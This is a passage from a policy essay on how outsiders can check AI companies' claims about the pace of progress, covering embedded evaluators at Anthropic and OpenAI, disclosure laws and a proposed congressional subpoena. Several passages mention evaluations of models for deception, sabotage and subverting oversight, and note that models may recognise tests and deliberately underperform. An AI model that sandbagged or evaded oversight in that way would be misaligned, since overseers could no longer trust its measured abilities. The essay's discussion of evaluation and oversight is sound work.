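| 1 | Older models rerun the same way | High: removes the effect of a changed test | Almost none | Exact, at once |
| 2 | Dates on which training ended | High: removes the effect of the release schedule | Low: shows how long the company held a model back | To the month, at release |
| 3 | Uncertainty | High: shows whether a change could be chance | Almost none | Exact, at once |
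| 4 | Settings and attempts | Medium to high: allows comparison at equal effort | Low, unless the scaffold itself is secret | Exact budget, general description of the scaffold |
| 5 | Labels for shared base models | Medium: stops double counting | Low to medium: shows how often the company pre-trains | Letters, at release |
| 6 | Scores of unreleased models | Very high: reveals the private frontier | Medium: shows how far ahead the company is | Exact, after a fixed delay |
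| 7 | Scores before and after post-training | High for causes, low for pace | Medium to high: shows what the recipe is worth | Exact to an evaluator, public after a delay |
| 8 | Compute by training stage | High for causes, low for pace | High: shows where to spend | Indexed at first, exact much later |

Scores for unreleased models rank sixth because they are more sensitive than the figures above them and can mislead without those figures. In the worked example, they changed the estimated pace the most, from 14 to 26, but it fell to 13 once the dates and the changed test were known.

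The two most sensitive figures mainly concern the cause of progress, so a company can let outsiders measure its pace quite accurately without revealing how it divides its compute or what its post-training adds. Confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold the first five figures and a much stronger one to withhold the last two. Someone who wants to know how much post-training contributes would rank the before-and-after scores near the top, because no combination of the other figures can replace them for a closed model.

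The order could also differ between companies. Training dates add almost nothing for a company that releases every model within days of finishing it. If a company's strongest model has been in private use for a year, the scores of its unreleased models matter more than everything else in the table.

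## Who can check a developer's figures

Even if a company published every figure on that list, outsiders would still have to trust that the figures were right. Suppose it reports that its unreleased model scores 165 on a capabilities index, 15 points more than its January model. An outsider can compare the claim with the company's other statements, review the evidence behind it, test the model on private tasks, or work inside the company and trace the figure to its source. These checks are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but evaluators inside a company don't always get everything an outside tester gets.

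### What each kind of check can miss

#### The developer's own report

A reader can check the arithmetic, compare the public models' scores with Epoch's and look for statements that contradict each other. None of this would catch a mistake in the company's scoring program or a disappointing model left off the chart.

A company's statement deserves more trust when a false one would cost it money. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in an S-1, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be careful when it told them in November that it had met its threshold for accelerating progress. But it based that statement on what it expected from future models, and an honest expectation can turn out wrong without being a false statement.

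#### Outside review of a report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in detail how an outside review works. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It gave METR the report with and without redactions, a critique by one of its own teams, and sample data from earlier tests. METR asked Anthropic to confirm an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that the argument depended on. It then followed up in writing and in interviews, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor and three significant issues, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

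METR also judged the redactions. It considered what kind of information they covered, whether the stated reasons were good, whether they were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found them reasonable, but asked Anthropic to summarise how it had ruled out a dramatic difference in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. The public report now says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, but it doesn't include the estimate. Readers therefore know only that METR saw a figure that bears directly on the pace of progress and found it adequate.

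A reviewer reads documents but doesn't rerun the tests. If a faulty scoring program produced the score of 165, every internal document would contain the same wrong number. The reviewer also has to suspect a problem before asking about it, and then trust the answers. METR could publish its checklist but not Anthropic's responses.

#### Private tasks run on the developer's model

An outsider who brings private tasks can find errors that a reviewer would miss. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, including METR's time horizon evaluation of GPT-5. In July 2026 Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people in charge of them, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists the results, which compare the model with pre-release checkpoints and recent OpenAI models.

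An outside tester needs both the old model and the new one to check a claim about pace. Suppose the outsider's tests put the new model at 158, seven points below the company's figure. The company may have inflated its score, or the outsider may have used a weaker scaffold. If the January model scores 144 on the same tests, the gain is 14 points, close to the 15 that the company reported, and the difference in level matters little for the pace. If the January model scores 151, the gain is only seven points, less than half of what the company reported, and the company should explain why.

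The company still decides which versions to provide and when. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that outsiders often received only the final version, shortly before release. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, so a tester would date its abilities months too late. The essay adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. A model that does might behave unusually well, or it might deliberately do worse, making the company's progress look slower than it is.

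#### Evaluators inside the company

Someone inside the company can open the file behind the score of 165, rerun the scoring program, ask who chose the settings, and look for models missing from the chart. They can also learn about problems that nobody would have put in a report.

Evaluators can't examine everything. Suppose a company has 1,000 sets of test results, ten of which contain a serious error, and an evaluator checks 50 at random. The sample has about a 60% chance of including none of the ten. The company's staff can help the evaluator decide where to look, but they can also steer the evaluator away from the errors, perhaps without meaning to.

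During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR had access to interviews and internal data but could not test the unreleased models. For its earlier report on four companies, METR had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and received information on trends in the pace of progress. A check on pace should combine internal records with testing, because the records show which models exist and when they were finished, and testing shows whether the scores are right.

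### The access agreements of 2026

#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators will therefore see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

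The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. It can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

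How much outsiders can check will depend largely on how narrow the redactions are. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment of acceleration, and it redacted heavily. It gives compute and training information as an example of what is commercially sensitive, but this is also the information outsiders most need to explain a change of pace. Even a right to redact only commercially sensitive information could therefore leave large gaps in the next report on acceleration.

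#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. In November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the agreements as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise states that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

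OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common rules on security, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The individual arrangements differ a good deal, as Mowshowitz shows by quoting them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator and company | Arrangement | Subject | Main limits on publication |
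|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Risk assessments | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in the largest RL run; monitoring | Redactions and requested delays |
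| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, publishes some findings |

Under Transluce's agreement, for example, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will study at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes that Transluce raises. If Transluce found that the internal model was far ahead of anything on sale, it could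 tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a test stopped working in July, Apollo needs either a signed statement or the test records to publish that. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to the agreement.

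All four OpenAI assessments concern alignment, safeguards or monitoring, and none measures how fast OpenAI's models are improving. But METR will have access to checkpoints from OpenAI's largest RL run to date. Running the same capability tests on an early and a late checkpoint would measure what that run added, a comparison that outsiders can't make on a closed model without such access. OpenAI would have to agree to widen the assessment and to let METR publish the result.

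### METR's principles and its dependence on the companies

METR, the only organisation in both programmes, accepts no payment for its risk assessments or evaluations. Its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks each of METR's evaluations of a model as either a partnership with the developer or made without the developer. The page also recommends regular assessments of three subjects, including how much automation speeds up the growth of capabilities inside a company.

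METR also insists on the right to disclose that a company has redacted material, and whether any finding depended significantly on that material. Without this right, a company could mislead readers by redacting selectively. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence, six that point to a rapid acceleration and four that don't, and the company removes five of the six. Readers would see one piece in favour and four against. If the evaluator can say that it based its conclusion on redacted evidence, readers at least know not to judge the conclusion by counting the visible pieces, though they still can't tell whether the evaluator weighed the hidden ones sensibly.

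#### Money and access

Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest. METR's funding update of August 2026 reports about $71 million in commitments over six months. The free model access Anthropic provides is probably worth little by comparison. If METR's two and a half full-time staff had used agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher, eleven weeks of work would have cost about $340,000 at list prices, or half a percent of those commitments.

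Access is much harder to replace. METR lists 15 reports on individual models or groups of models, and it made 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. Outside evaluators can't test an unreleased closed model without the developer's cooperation, so a company that dislikes one report can decline to take part in the next. METR acknowledged in its report on the four companies that its need for good relations with them had affected the process.

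Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before METR's assessment appeared, that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

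METR has since weakened part of this criticism by publicly disagreeing with Anthropic in November, which showed that friendly evaluators can publish unwelcome findings. But METR's good record does not answer the objection about revocable authority, because either side can still end the agreement.

#### Recruitment

Few people understand frontier training well enough to assess it, and the companies want to hire most of them. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient now. OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods, a standard way to limit moves between an evaluator and the company it assesses. Companies can also try to buy an evaluator's firm. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but most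 other industries would not consider an assessor independent if it had discussed its own sale price with a client.

#### Is this auditing?

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Cotra has a related worry about the current enthusiasm for audits, which is that an auditor compares a specific claim with a settled standard, but companies don't yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and nobody has settled methods for measuring that risk.

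Claims about pace are much better suited to an auditor. Someone with access to the records and the model could check in days whether it finished training in August and scored 165 with the stated settings. Explaining what caused the improvement would still take an evaluator's judgment, and METR's figure of 80% for AI's share, for example, is uncertain. A company could therefore hire an ordinary auditor to check the scores and dates and reserve scarce experts for the explanation.

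### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks when they put the model on the market, but the public gets at most a summary. They must normally also have independent outside evaluators assess the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified.

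The duties mainly concern models that a company sells or intends to sell in Europe. A company must also notify the Commission when a model's training compute passes, or is going to pass, 10²⁵ operations, so officials may hear about a model before its release. A model that a company uses only for its own research can fall outside the rules.

Two provisions bear indirectly on the pace of AI progress. The AI Office can ask for a model's technical documentation, which covers the compute and time used to train it. The code also asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have reached. Officials could reconstruct part of a company's record from a series of such documents. But the company doesn't have to put its models' scores on a common scale, and outsiders would not see what officials reconstructed.

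#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and RL. These companies must publish a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to use any. They may redact trade secrets if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the original for five years.

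SB 53 goes further than the European rules on unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. A company that considers automated research a catastrophic risk might describe the pace of that research in its summary, but the law requires only a summary of the assessment, not the underlying scores.

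New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, with the same revenue threshold, public frameworks and similar reporting. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports.

#### The White House accord

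In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). On 3 December, the companies' leaders and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and agree on minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that they have also set a January date for reviews by their boards.

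Anthropic and OpenAI may already have met the first deadline, because both say their work with evaluators is part of fulfilling the accord. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with "auditors or evaluators", which would cover anything from a six-week visit to a permanent team.

Neither these laws nor the accord requires a company to disclose how fast its models are improving. The state laws cover whether a company has assessed the danger, the European rules cover that and some information about each model's size, and the accord calls for controls and someone to check them. A company could comply with all of them without telling anyone outside how its latest unreleased model compares with the previous one.

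### Should Congress subpoena the evidence?

After METR's assessment appeared, the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed in The Argument that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which means legally ordering it to hand over documents or testify. Mowshowitz endorsed the idea and suggested that Congress ask for the full report and everything else Anthropic and Amodei know.

The UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade requested the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something does not justify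 withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is strong because the harm Anthropic describes comes from competitors reading the figures, and a parliamentary committee is not a competitor. Anthropic had also shown the same material to METR. But a Commons committee has little practical power over a company based abroad. Congress can compel an American company to answer and doesn't depend on the company's goodwill for its next request. It could also take testimony under oath and ask for records that METR never requested.

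The main case against a subpoena is that the figures might leak to rival developers. Even METR, which regularly handles company secrets, has been attacked. METR (2026) reported that someone stole a key to its account for public models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. A congressional committee would give many more people access, and the Constitution protects members who read a document aloud in a debate.

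A subpoena could also punish openness. The report exists only because Anthropic invited METR in. If allowing an outside assessment leads to a legal demand for everything the assessor saw, other companies may refuse assessments or write less down. Congress could reduce this problem by making the same demand of every frontier developer, so that companies gain nothing by keeping evaluators out.

Legislators might also struggle to interpret what they received. METR's experts were unsure how to combine the redacted evidence, and a committee would see only a snapshot of a fast-moving field. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee drawn from both chambers to deal with automated AI research. Such a committee could hire technical staff and repeat its requests every few months.

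Congress could start with a smaller request than the one Mowshowitz describes, asking every developer for the scores and completion dates of its unreleased models. A committee could use these to estimate the current pace of progress, and a leak would help rivals far less than a leak of details about training methods or compute. If the scores showed that progress was still accelerating, the committee could then ask for the redacted explanations.
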